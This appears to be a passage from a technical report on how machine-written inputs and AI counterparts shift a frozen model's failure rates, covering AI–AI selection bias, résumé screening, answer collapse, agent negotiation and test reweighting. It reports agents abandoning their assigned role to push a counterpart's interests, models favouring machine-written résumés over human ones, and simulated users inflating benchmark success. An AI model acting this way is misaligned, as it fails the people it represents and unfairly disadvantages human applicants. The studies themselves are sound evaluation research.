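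Many models tend to pick the first text in a pair, or the second, regardless of content. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, give the example of a model that picks the first text 80% of the time regardless of content, and the machine-written text in 90% of the remaining cases. If each pair appears in both orders, the model picks the machine-written text 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58% of the time. Using both orders keeps the position bias from favouring either author, but the bias still makes a strong preference look weak. The tester should therefore also look separately at pairs where the model picks the same text in both orders.

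Text length also needs a limit. When Laurito and colleagues set none, models wrote abstracts two to three times as long as the human ones. Authorship labels need to be removed because they can reverse the result. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), models chose AI-generated writing only 29.8% of the time when it was correctly labelled. Even a filename can affect a model's judgement of identical text, according to *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026).

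Quality is harder to control, because the machine-written version may be better. Laurito's team asked people to make the same choices without knowing who or what had written each text. *Reply to Yu et al* (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) defines bias as the amount by which models choose machine-written text more often than people do. This makes human taste the standard, which is reasonable for deciding whether a preference is fair. An operator who only wants to know whether a new input mix will change a model's choices doesn't need to decide that, since a justified preference changes them too.

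### Choosing between two descriptions

Laurito and colleagues tested descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. For the products, GPT-4 reduced each human advertisement to a list of features, and five models each wrote a new advertisement from the list. For the papers, the models wrote abstracts from the full text. The same five models then chose which product, paper or film to recommend. Thirteen research assistants, six for each kind of item, chose between the human texts and those by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

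| Items | Model that wrote the text | Models chose the machine version | People chose the machine version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

The product result is the most convincing, with a gap of 53 percentage points between models and people for GPT-4's text, but six judges are too few to measure that gap precisely. The film results are weaker evidence because the models wrote their summaries from only the title and year, so the two versions could contain different facts.

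Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed the data and found that in a typical run, the order of the options decided the choice for about 40% of items. Llama 3.1 70B picked its own product descriptions 63% of the time overall, but 83% of the time excluding those items.

All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and there seems to be no published replication on models from 2026. The closest newer evidence is *E-GEO* (2025), in which seven models rewrote product descriptions to make AI systems rank them higher. Rewrites by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose in the rankings on average, while those by GPT-4o-mini fell. When GPT-5 did the ranking, it tended to place Claude's rewrites below the originals, but the other four rankers did the opposite. The prompt asked for a higher rank, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of machine authorship, though it does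 suggest that no single preference rate will hold for all machine-written text.

### A model's own text or any model's text

Which text can bias a model's choices depends on whether the model favours only its own writing or machine-written text in general. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reported the narrower effect, known as self-preference. Models rated their own texts higher than texts that human annotators considered equally good, and the effect was stronger in models that were better at recognizing their own output.

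Żatuchin looked for self-preference in the data from Laurito and colleagues. Because the same five models wrote and chose, their results form a grid for each kind of item. Let y_ij be how often model j chose model i's text over the human one:

y_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + γ·[i = j] + e_ij

Here μ is the overall average, a_i is the general appeal of writer i's text, b_j is model j's general preference for machine-written text, and e_ij is noise. The term in brackets is 1 when a model judges its own text and 0 otherwise, so γ measures self-preference. For products, models chose their own text 78.8% of the time and other models' text 77.5% of the time, so γ was 1.3 percentage points. Across all three datasets, γ was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Each of the five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time.

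These models therefore had largely the same preferences, although the analysis could have missed a self-preference of two or three points. The result is relevant to the company Żatuchin runs, which measures how AI systems describe brands, but the calculation uses public data.

Other studies of self-preference disagree, partly because a model's own answer is sometimes the better one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) notes that a strong model may be right to choose its own answer over a weak model's every time. According to Żatuchin's review, that paper found that only about half of previously reported cases held up under a stricter test. The review also cites *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), which found that most self-preference by strong models on checkable tasks was justified because their answers were correct. In another study in the review, eight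 of 20 models favoured their own text and nine favoured the alternative.

In *LLM-REVal* (2025), model reviewers preferred machine-written papers in 66% of comparisons and human-written papers in 26%. They accepted 78% of the machine-written papers and 49% of the human-written ones. These were different papers on similar topics, so the gap could come from their content as well as their wording. Pairing human-written and machine-written versions of the same paper would help separate the two effects.

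### Screening job applications

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested models that screen job applicants. They took 2,245 résumés written before language models were widely used, removed the opening summary from each, and had models write a new one from the rest of the résumé. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one, shown in random order. To limit the effect of length, the researchers told the models to keep their summaries within the length range of the middle half of the human summaries.

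After statistical controls for wording and similarity to the rest of the résumé, the larger models had a bias of 67% to 82% toward their own summaries. This bias is the difference between two probabilities, so GPT-4o's 82% means it chose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%.

However, the machine-written summaries may have contained more useful facts. The models that wrote them had the whole résumé to draw on, while the screening model saw only the two summaries, and some human summaries were just a few words long. Xu and colleagues therefore ran a second version in which models polished the human summary without changing the candidate's qualifications. The preference was generally weaker, but for some models it still exceeded 90%. The researchers also asked 18 people to compare summaries. The three models in this comparison consistently chose their own summaries,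 even where people preferred the human one.

The pattern was less consistent when both summaries came from models. After the controls, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own text over two other models' text, GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek-V3's text over its own, and Llama 3.3 70B showed little self-preference. None of the three had a significant self-preference when measured against the annotators' choices. The models' apparent preference for their own résumés is therefore probably in large part a preference for machine-written ones.

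Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting. A model picked four résumés from a pool of ten, which contained a human-written and a machine-written version for each of five candidates. Across 24 occupations, the machine-written versions were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist.

This kind of preference can do more harm to people who write their own text as machine-written text becomes more common, even if the preference stays the same. Suppose 100 applicants compete for 20 places, and a machine-written application is 1.5 times as likely to succeed as a human-written one. An applicant who writes without a model has a 19.0% chance if 10 of the 100 use one, and a 13.8% chance if 90 do.

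Telling the screening model to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the text lowered GPT-4o's bias from 82% to 61% and Llama's from 79% to 30%. A majority vote with two small models lowered the bias further, to 30% and 23%. But two coin flips in place of the small models would halve the large model's bias, because the large model would decide only when the coins disagreed. Much of the gain may come from adding near-random votes, which would also make the screening less reliable.

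### Answering from rewritten sources

Style can affect a model's output when the model chooses between texts. It is less likely to when the model looks up a fact, and the best paired test of fact lookup found almost no effect. In *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) gave four models 2,391 questions with five Wikipedia pages each. They then had Gemma 3 27B or Llama 3.3 70B paraphrase every paragraph and asked the same questions again.

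| Model that answers | Accuracy with original pages | With Gemma's paraphrases | With Llama's paraphrases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 81.3% | 80.5% | 81.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 80.6% | 79.4% | 80.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 73.9% | 77.0% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.0% | 79.8% | 79.8% |

The only statistically significant change was a gain for Mistral-Nemo with Gemma's paraphrases. Whether the rewritten text kept the correct answer mattered more. The paraphrases kept it in about 99% of the pages that contained it. Llama's summaries kept it in 94.4%, and three of the four models lost roughly 4 to 9 points of accuracy with them. The fourth, Mistral-Nemo, improved with summaries, probably because it handled long inputs poorly.

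An older experiment suggests that a model's preference can depend on the task. In *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 rate human passages and machine paraphrases. Both models scored their own paraphrases higher when the prompt asked about quality. When it asked how well a passage answered a question, GPT-3.5's preference was no longer significant, though Llama 2 still favoured its own text.

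GPT-3.5 strongly favoured one kind of machine-written passage, the kind a model wrote directly from a question and its answer. It chose these over the human passages 86% of the time on one dataset and 75% on another. These passages were probably more relevant to the question, so the result may reflect their content more than their style.

Machine-written sources that are faithful rewrites thus probably leave factual answers unchanged or slightly better. Yu and colleagues likewise found that accuracy held steady as polished articles filled the search results. Real machine-written pages, however, can contain new errors, as many of the AI-generated newspaper articles did. A paired test deliberately excludes such errors, but f_M in the failure-rate formula includes them, so an operator needs a second test on real machine-written pages, with the facts checked.

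### Feeding a model its own answers

Druck and Smith studied questions without a single right answer, such as "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" For each question, a model with fixed weights wrote ten answers from pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for that question. The model then expanded one or more of these answers into online articles, under instructions not to change the substance. In the next round, it answered the question again with the new articles among its sources.

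They ran three variants:

| Variant | Change to the sources in each round | Maximum rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replace All | New articles replace every source | 10 |
| Replace One | One article replaces one original page | 20 |
| Search | One article joins the pool, and a search tool retrieves the ten most relevant passages | 30 |

Druck and Smith call answers "collapsed" when they become nearly identical. For comparison questions like the one about streamers, this meant that all ten answers named exactly the same items. For other open questions, it meant that GPT-5.2 classified all ten pairs of answers it compared as paraphrases.

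By this definition, 1,216 of 1,528 simulations (79.6%) ended in collapse. About 126 simulations (8%) already met the definition at the start, based on adding up the starting rates for the separate experiments. In a control run without new articles, the answers did not collapse and varied only as much as random sampling would produce.

| Variant and model | Comparison questions collapsed, start and end | Other open questions collapsed, start and end |
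| --- | --- | --- |
| Replace All, GPT-5.2 Chat | 3%, 88% | 30%, 91% |
| Replace One, GPT-5.2 Chat | 3%, 88% | 21%, 95% |
| Search, GPT-5.2 Chat | 2%, 77% | 32%, 75% |
| Search, GPT-5.2 | 7%, 74% | 8%, 83% |
| Replace One, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2%, 92% | 11%, 98% |
| Replace One, Gemini 3 Pro | 3%, 80% | 7%, 69% |

Replacing one of the five to ten original pages that GPT-5.2 Chat was reading with an article raised the share of comparison questions that collapsed from 3% to 22.8%. Replacing every page raised it only a little further, to 28.7%. For other open questions, one article raised the share from 21% to 50.9%.

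Gemini 3 Pro collapsed less often than the other models. It also more often named items that few of its sources mentioned, which may have preserved some variety. But on questions that all three models answered, most of the differences were within the margin of error. GPT-5.2 Chat also started from different pages than the other two.

One article may matter so much because the model cites its own articles more often than other pages. After the first substitution, the model's own articles had a citation rate of 38.9%, compared with 9.4% for machine-written original pages and 7.4% for human-written ones. Among sources that GPT-5.2 had given top marks for relevance, organization and directness, the rates were 38.2% for the model's own articles and 13.3% for original pages. When Druck and Smith controlled for eight quality scores, being the model's own article added 26 percentage points to the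 citation rate, while being an ordinary machine-written page added nothing.

### How far the simulations reach

In the simulations, each new article differs from the page it replaces in content as well as authorship, so they are not a paired substitution test. The new article condenses what the model took from all its sources into a direct answer to the exact question. The control run shows that repeated sampling alone doesn't cause collapse, but not whether the cause is the article's style or the answer it contains. The same answer written up by a person might have the same effect. A tester could check this by giving the model that answer in a person's words and, separately, an article based on another model's answer.

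Ordinary machine-written text didn't have this effect. In the Replace One experiments, models had written 39.7% of the original pages for the comparison questions, yet only about 3% of these questions had collapsed at the start. The relevant measure of exposure here is therefore the share of sources that restate the model's own answer to the same question. That share is probably far smaller than the machine-written share, and nobody seems to have measured it.

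The simulated web also receives no new human writing. In Replace One, every original page is gone by round 10. In Search, the original pages stay available, but only the model adds new ones. On the real web, people report new events and opinions, and different models write articles in response to differently worded questions. Separate chains of articles might also preserve some variety. When Druck and Smith ran the Twitch question nine times, different streamers remained each time.

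Both work for Graphite, a marketing agency whose services could look more valuable if one article can decide which brands an assistant names. They have published their raw data, so others can check the result. The result is strong evidence that this feedback loop can narrow a model's answers, but it provides little evidence of how often that happens outside a simulation.

### What an accuracy score misses

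Accuracy scores compare answers with a correct one, so they don't change when a model switches from one acceptable answer to another. For example, a shopping assistant can start recommending different products of equal quality, a screening model can start selecting different candidates with equal qualifications, and an assistant can start crediting different sources.

A loss of variety also can't be seen in a single answer, which may be as good as before. GPT-5.2 rated the model's own articles as accurate as the original pages and much more direct, so a person who asks once may get a good answer, but everyone who asks may get the same one. Items that only a few answers named at first usually disappeared by the end of the simulations, as did 7% to 10% of the items that all ten answers had named.

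If answers become identical, errors are also harder to catch. Suppose a model answers 100 factual questions ten times each and gets 90% of the answers right. If its errors are independent, the majority answer to each question is almost always correct. If all ten answers to each question are the same, ten questions get a wrong answer every time, and asking again doesn't reveal the error. Accuracy is 90% in both cases, so to tell them apart, a tester has to ask each question several times and record how much the answers differ.

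## Testing how AI counterparts change a model's behaviour

A model and its counterpart influence each other's later messages, whereas a web page stays the same whatever the model does. A tester therefore has to compare whole conversations to find out whether a frozen model behaves differently with an AI counterpart than with a person. In the failure-rate formula, f_H is here the failure rate in conversations with people, and f_M is the rate in conversations with AI systems.

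### How an AI counterpart differs from a person

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play customers in the same 165 tasks. The tasks come from τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles requests to an airline or a shop. GPT-4o's messages differed from people's in several ways.

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
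| --- | --- | --- |
| Are short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Are polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The simulated customers also tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, while people often waited for the agent to ask. The difference in message length may not hold generally. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated customers and people wrote about the same number of words per message, though the simulated customers were again about twice as polite.

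People adjust to the situation in ways models often don't. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated in 56.1% of decisions when they kept the same partner and 28.5% when their partners changed. Gemma's rate fell only from 93% to 88%, Qwen cooperated every time, and Phi cooperated more when partners changed. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) found that pairs of models responded less to each other's actions than pairs of people did.

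How quickly an AI counterpart replies can affect a model's choices more than anything it writes. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which customers' agents search for restaurants or contractors, question the businesses' agents, and pay. Every model they tested strongly favoured the first proposal it received, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. The market had no human participants, but in a mixed market, a seller's agent that replies in seconds could win orders from a shopkeeper who makes a better offer an hour later.

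Software doesn't get tired or bored, so an AI counterpart can keep asking long after most people would give up. Because many models learn from overlapping data, two of them may misread a contract in the same way, with nobody in the conversation to notice.

### Designing the test

The tester keeps the model, its instructions, the task and the opening message the same, and varies who the model talks to and what information it has about them. The table shows invented failure rates for a chatbot that handles refunds.

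| Actual counterpart | No label | Label: person | Label: AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person | 4% | 4% | 6% |
| AI system | 7% | 6% | 9% |

With truthful labels, the chatbot fails 4% of the time with people and 9% of the time with AI systems. Labelling people as AI raises the rate from 4% to 6%, so the label accounts for two percentage points of the five-point difference. The other three come from how AI counterparts behave. An operator could remove the label's effect by withholding the label, but that would not remove the effect of the behaviour.

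Conversations diverge after the opening message, so each experimental condition needs many of them. AI counterparts are cheaper to run than human participants, who have to be recruited and paid. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) therefore recommends large experiments between AI systems, with smaller human samples to correct the results. It describes the existing evidence as mixed on whether people and AI systems negotiate alike.

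Few experiments include both human and AI counterparts. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) does, with 234 people playing a repeated cooperation game against either GPT-5.2 or another person, but it studies the people's behaviour rather than the model's. Most of the experiments below cover only part of the table, because they either change only the label or leave people out.

### Recognising the other model

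If a counterpart isn't labelled, a model can adapt to the counterpart's identity only if it can infer that identity. In *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2025) had models from five families, such as GPT and Claude, read other models' answers and choose which family had written them.

Many models identified over 90% of the answers written by their own family, but much of this apparent self-recognition may come from a habit of naming that family whoever wrote the answer. On mathematics answers, GPT models scored only 0.37 on the F1 measure, which also penalizes false matches. If the five families were equally common, a model that always named its own family would score 0.33, even though it would identify all of its family's answers.

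Models identified 33.8% of the answers from models released before their own training data ended, and 14.9% of the answers from models released later. A frozen model's training data never gets newer, so it won't be able to recognize a growing share of its counterparts from their writing.

In another experiment, Choi and colleagues had one model explain mathematics problems to a second, which then solved them. When they told the first model which one it was helping, accuracy rose by up to 10% for the weaker solvers but hardly at all for the strongest.

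### What a label can change

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested how labels on scripted peers affect a model's answers. Twelve models answered questions after seeing seven peers agree on a wrong answer. The researchers kept the peers' answers the same, changed the peers' labels, and told the model which group it belonged to.

| Label on the seven peers | Model adopted the wrong answer |
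| --- | --- |
| None | 13.3% |
| AI assistants | 17.4% |
| Human participants | 11.8% |
| Same model family | 16.4% |
| GPT models (for models from other families) | 6.9% |
| Same colour group | 16.4% |
| Other colour group | 4.2% |

The meaningless colour groups, blue and green, made a difference of 12.2 percentage points, compared with 5.6 for AI and human labels. In a test with only AI and human labels, a general preference for one's own group could therefore look like a special trust in AI. When the models reasoned before answering, they adopted the wrong answer of unlabelled peers only 6.7% of the time, and most label effects were no longer significant.

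False labels can influence agents as much as true ones. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), groups of agents split into factions along labels that named their model families. When the labels were wrong, the factions followed the labels rather than the actual models. Similarity in writing style was too weak to explain the split.

Label effects can also depend on the prompt's wording. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of models play a 20-round game in which each player receives 10 points per round and chooses how many to put into a common pool. The pool grows by 60% and the players split it equally, so each contributed point returns 0.8 points to each player. Contributing therefore increases the pair's total but reduces the contributor's own. The researchers told each model either that it was playing "another AI agent" or,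 falsely, that it was playing itself.

With cooperative instructions on both sides, GPT-4o contributed 2.25 fewer points per round when it was told it was playing against itself. With selfish instructions, it contributed 2.98 more. Long and Teplica then reworded the prompt and stopped repeating the rules and asking for reasoning. The differences shrank to 0.47 fewer points with cooperative instructions and 0.15 more with selfish ones. A label effect measured with one prompt may therefore be weak evidence about how a model behaves in deployment.

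In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models make one choice in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The researchers told each model how similar the other player was to it, on a scale from 0% to 100%. When the prompt left this out, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly every time. As the score rose, six of the nine switched to full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.

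In many of their written explanations, the models treat the score b as the probability that the other player makes the same choice, and assume that the other player otherwise defects. Suppose two cooperators earn 3 points each, two defectors earn 2 each, and a lone defector earns 4 while the cooperator earns 0. The expected value is then 3b for cooperating and 2 for defecting, so cooperating is better if b is above two-thirds. GPT 5.4 mini instead tended to treat the other player's choice as independent of its own. Defecting always earns more under that assumption, and the model defected even when b was 100%.

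Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often (70% of the time) when the similarity score was 80%, and never at the highest scores. The rates are rough because each setting had only ten samples, but the models' patterns differed enough to show that one model's result can't be used in place of another's. Claude and Gemini also responded to similarity scores that were random noise.

### Losing the assigned role

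Behaviour can change during a conversation without any label. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) examines agents that abandon their own role and imitate their counterpart's. For example, a customer's agent might begin to recommend the hotel's premium package. Across more than 2,500 conversations about hotel rooms, cars and supplies, the rate of echoing ranged from 5% to 70% depending on the customer's model. Echoing began after about seven or eight turns on average, and customer agents echoed more often than seller agents.

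The rate was 37.7% for models without reasoning and 32.8% for models with it, and more reasoning effort made no difference. Yet 93% of all conversations ended in a transaction. A tester who counts only completed bookings would miss the problem, because an agent that has started to argue for the hotel can still book a room.

Shekkizhar and colleagues argue, plausibly, that people would normally notice and correct such a slip, but they ran no conversations with human counterparts. They therefore measured how often failures occur with AI counterparts, but not how much that rate differs from the rate with human ones.

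Two later papers support the idea that the agents reinforce each other's mistakes. *SPASM* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which one agent slips into the wrong role and both then treat the slip as a pattern to continue. In one example, an agent meant to be asking for advice tells its adviser, "I'm here for you." *ATC* (2026) found that agents that left their own role often took on another agent's instead of drifting at random.

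Long conversations between copies of one model can drift much further. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved into spiritual or meditative language, and then into strings of symbols, within the first half of their dialogue and stayed there. So did copies of three other models, including Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also classified the text, so the result depends partly on its judgement.

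Models can drift in different directions. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) scored the emotional tone of messages. Between the early and late parts of the conversation, the score for neutral tone fell from 0.57 to 0.46 for Claude Haiku but rose from 0.66 to 0.79 for Grok 4.1. A short exchange about a refund may end before the model drifts, but a team of agents that runs for days without a person has more time to do so. A test should therefore last as long as the deployment's longest conversations.

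### Tests with an AI in the user's place

Many pre-release tests of agents already use an AI counterpart, because simulated users are cheaper and faster than people. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as the agent in every test. It succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people and on up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer than with people. Simulated customers made the tasks easier by volunteering information and going along with the agent's errors.

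The result also depends on which model plays the customer. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent and found a success rate of 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who upgraded only the customer model could therefore report a higher success rate for the same agent.

Seshadri and colleagues also recruited people in four countries for 18 of the tasks, chosen so that GPT-4o's success rate with simulated customers would average 50%. With US participants the average was 45.2%, but the differences were larger on individual tasks. On tasks where GPT-4o had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, its success rate with people was 39.0%.

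Part of this mismatch is probably chance, since each difficulty rating came from only five runs. A task with a true success rate of 20% will fail five times in a row about a third of the time. Chance is less likely to explain the gap between groups of people. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A single value of f_H doesn't show this difference, which remained after adjustment for age, education and experience with AI.

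Simulated users can also spoil a test without affecting its score. *UserProxyBench* (2026) gives the example of a simulated customer that states its phone number before the agent asks. The agent then passes without having shown that it can gather information.

These tests with simulated customers misrepresent people, and they only partly prepare a model for AI counterparts. A simulated customer follows a script and pretends to be human. A real customer's agent has an owner, private limits and tools, and may bargain. Success with a simulator is therefore reasonable evidence of how a model will handle an agent returning shoes, but weak evidence of how it will handle one negotiating a discount.

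If real AI customers behaved like the easiest simulator, the failure rate would be 22.2% with AI customers (f_M) and 36.4% with human customers (f_H). Raising the share of AI customers from zero to 40% would then reduce the overall failure rate from 36.4% to 30.7%. But an operator who took 22.2% as the failure rate with human customers would underestimate that rate by about 14 percentage points.

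### When only the other side improves

The value of f_M for a frozen model depends on which AI system it faces. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real goods. Claude agents represented 69 employees for a week and agreed on prices for their belongings without consulting them. In the version that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two parallel versions, each agent had a 50% chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5.

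Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. The seller's model was the same in both cases, so the better buyer seems to have lowered the average price by $5.55, although the two averages cover different items. When Anthropic compared prices for the same item, an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer, which is still a lot given the median price of $12. The participants didn't seem to notice the difference between models. They rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a seven-point scale.

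*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts in which the buyer knew more about demand than the seller. It measures how the two sides split the surplus, the total gain from the trade. The table gives the buyer's share for two OpenAI models, of which GPT-5.2 is the stronger.

| Seller | GPT-5-mini as buyer | GPT-5.2 as buyer |
| --- | --- | --- |
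| GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.2% | 37.9% |

A negotiation test can be accurate for the counterparts it includes but not for others. Suppose a company tests GPT-5-mini as its seller against buyers that use the same model, and the seller keeps 58.1% of the surplus. If the buyers then upgrade to GPT-5.2, the seller keeps 47.7%. On a contract with a surplus of $100,000, the company gets $10,400 less, although its own model, instructions and goods are unchanged.

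The same upgrade lowers a GPT-5.2 seller's share by only 2.7 percentage points, so a stronger model can be less sensitive to its counterpart. Changing the seller moves the split by 6.7 or 14.4 points, depending on the buyer, which is more on average than changing the buyer does. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) likewise found that the seller's model mattered more than the buyer's in simulated consumer sales.

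General capability doesn't reliably predict the outcome of a negotiation between models from different companies. When selling to other companies' best models, Alibaba's strongest Qwen model kept 27% of the surplus, while Google's Gemini kept 48%. A tester therefore has to rerun the negotiations with each new counterpart, because its benchmark scores aren't enough to estimate its effect.

### Instructions, protocols and training

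Developers can reply that these differences will narrow with better instructions, fixed protocols and training on multi-agent tasks. The evidence on instructions is mixed. Anthropic found no significant benefit from telling agents to bargain aggressively. In Liang and Xu's experiments, by contrast, the stated cost of delay accounted for 90% of the variation that their design could explain in the agents' split. Both agents knew this cost, so it changed the terms of the bargaining and not just its tone.

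Instructions do less to make an AI counterpart behave like a person. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt for GPT-5-mini based on the differences they had found. Some features became more human, but the model's overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), a prompt for short, humanlike messages raised the share of participants who took GPT-5 for a person from 12% to 59%. The share was 84% for human partners, and participants still rated them higher on every question in the exit survey.

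Fixed protocols work better against role loss. When Shekkizhar and colleagues required agents to state their role in a separate field of every message, echoing fell to about 9%. But they couldn't test this on the Gemini models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest rate of echoing without the protocol, so the improvement looks larger than it would if the same models were compared.

In negotiations, a protocol can change the outcome without making it better. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, the buyer's share between two copies of GPT-5-mini rose from 41.9% to 51.3%, almost as large a change as upgrading the buyer produced. With two of the Gemini models, the same rule shifted the outcome in favour of sellers. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that a template for proposing trades made agents' offers clearer but no more effective. A protocol therefore needs to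 be tested with each model that will use it.

Training has produced the largest gains. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to bargain. The model earned more than twice the reward of much larger models, including GPT-5.4, and also did well against stronger counterparts it had not met in training. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) reports that training on cooperative tasks improved three small models on seven tasks they had not seen. Rewarding useful information along the way gained about three points more per task than rewarding only the team's final result.

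Results from training may still not carry over to every partner. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) describes existing methods as brittle because agents learn to rely on their training partners and fail with new ones. The paper's method did better with unfamiliar partners.

Training changes a model's weights, so it can't help a model whose weights stay frozen. Training that model's counterparts can leave it worse off. If a supplier replaces its sales agent with one trained to bargain, a frozen purchasing agent faces a tougher opponent than any in its original tests.

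## Judging whether earlier test results still hold

When the mix of inputs changes, an operator can often reweight old test results to match the new mix, and needs new tests only for the kinds of input that the old ones barely covered. This works only if the old record shows who wrote each input and how the model did on each kind.

### The procedure

The tester starts by recording the channel, date and author of each input in the original tests. The author may be a person, a named model, or a person with a model's help. If nobody kept track of authorship at the time, a detector can supply rough labels afterwards. Suppose 50 of 1,000 test inputs are machine-written, and the detector has 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity. It flags about 50 inputs, which matches the true number, but only 40 of those are machine-written, and it labels the other ten machine-written inputs as human.

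The tester then draws a random sample of recent inputs from the model's logs and sorts them into the same groups. With 400 inputs, the tester can estimate a share of 40% to within about five percentage points, before allowing for detector errors. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that the EU's AI Office told AI companies in July that information about how people use a model complements pre-release tests.

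If the new shares match the old ones to within sampling error, the mix is no reason to discard the old result. If they differ, the tester multiplies each group's old failure rate by its new share and adds the products, as in the failure-rate formula. Suppose a model failed on 19 of 950 human inputs (2%) and 3 of 50 machine-written ones (6%), or 2.2% overall. If 40% of inputs are now machine-written, the reweighted rate is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 6% = 3.6%. The 50 machine-written inputs now account for about 96% of the estimate's sampling variance, so the tester should add new tests of machine-written inputs.

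### The rule of three

Tests for serious failures often find none. Reweighting those results to match a new mix of inputs then gives an estimated failure rate of zero, whatever the mix. In this case, an upper bound is more useful, meaning the highest failure rate that the results can't reasonably rule out.

If the true failure rate is p and the inputs are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in n inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

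(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Take a test of 1,000 inputs, 50 of them machine-written, with no failures.

| Inputs | Number | 95% upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| Human-written | 950 | About 0.3% |
| Machine-written | 50 | 6% |

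The 0.3% bound for the whole test applies to the tester's mix, in which 5% of inputs were machine-written. If that share rises to 40%, combining the separate bounds gives 0.6 × 0.32% + 0.4 × 6%, or about 2.6%.

The bound rises almost ninefold because 40% of the inputs now belong to a group in which the tester checked only 50 examples. The model hasn't become worse, and it may still never fail. If its true failure rate is 0.1% on both kinds of input, the rate stays at 0.1% after the change.

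Adding separate bounds is slightly too cautious, because it assumes that both groups are at their worst at once. With the original 5% share, the same method gives 0.6%, twice the bound for the whole test. A tighter calculation asks which pairs of failure rates would produce no failures in the whole test at least 5% of the time. These are roughly the pairs for which

950·f_H + 50·f_M ≤ 3

At a 40% share, the worst such pair has f_H = 0 and f_M = 6%, which gives an overall rate of 2.4%. At the original 5% share, this method gives 0.3%, as it should. For any number of groups, the bound is 3 times the largest value of w/n, where w is a group's new share and n is its number of old tests.

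The operator can use the same calculation to find how many new tests it needs. To bring the bound back to 0.3% at a 40% share, 0.4/n has to fall to 0.001, so n, the number of machine-written inputs, must be 400. The operator already has 50 and needs 350 more without a failure. The 950 human-written inputs are enough. A single failure among the 400 would raise that group's own bound from 0.75% to about 1.2%, since the 3 in the rule becomes roughly 4.7.

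### When reweighting can't help

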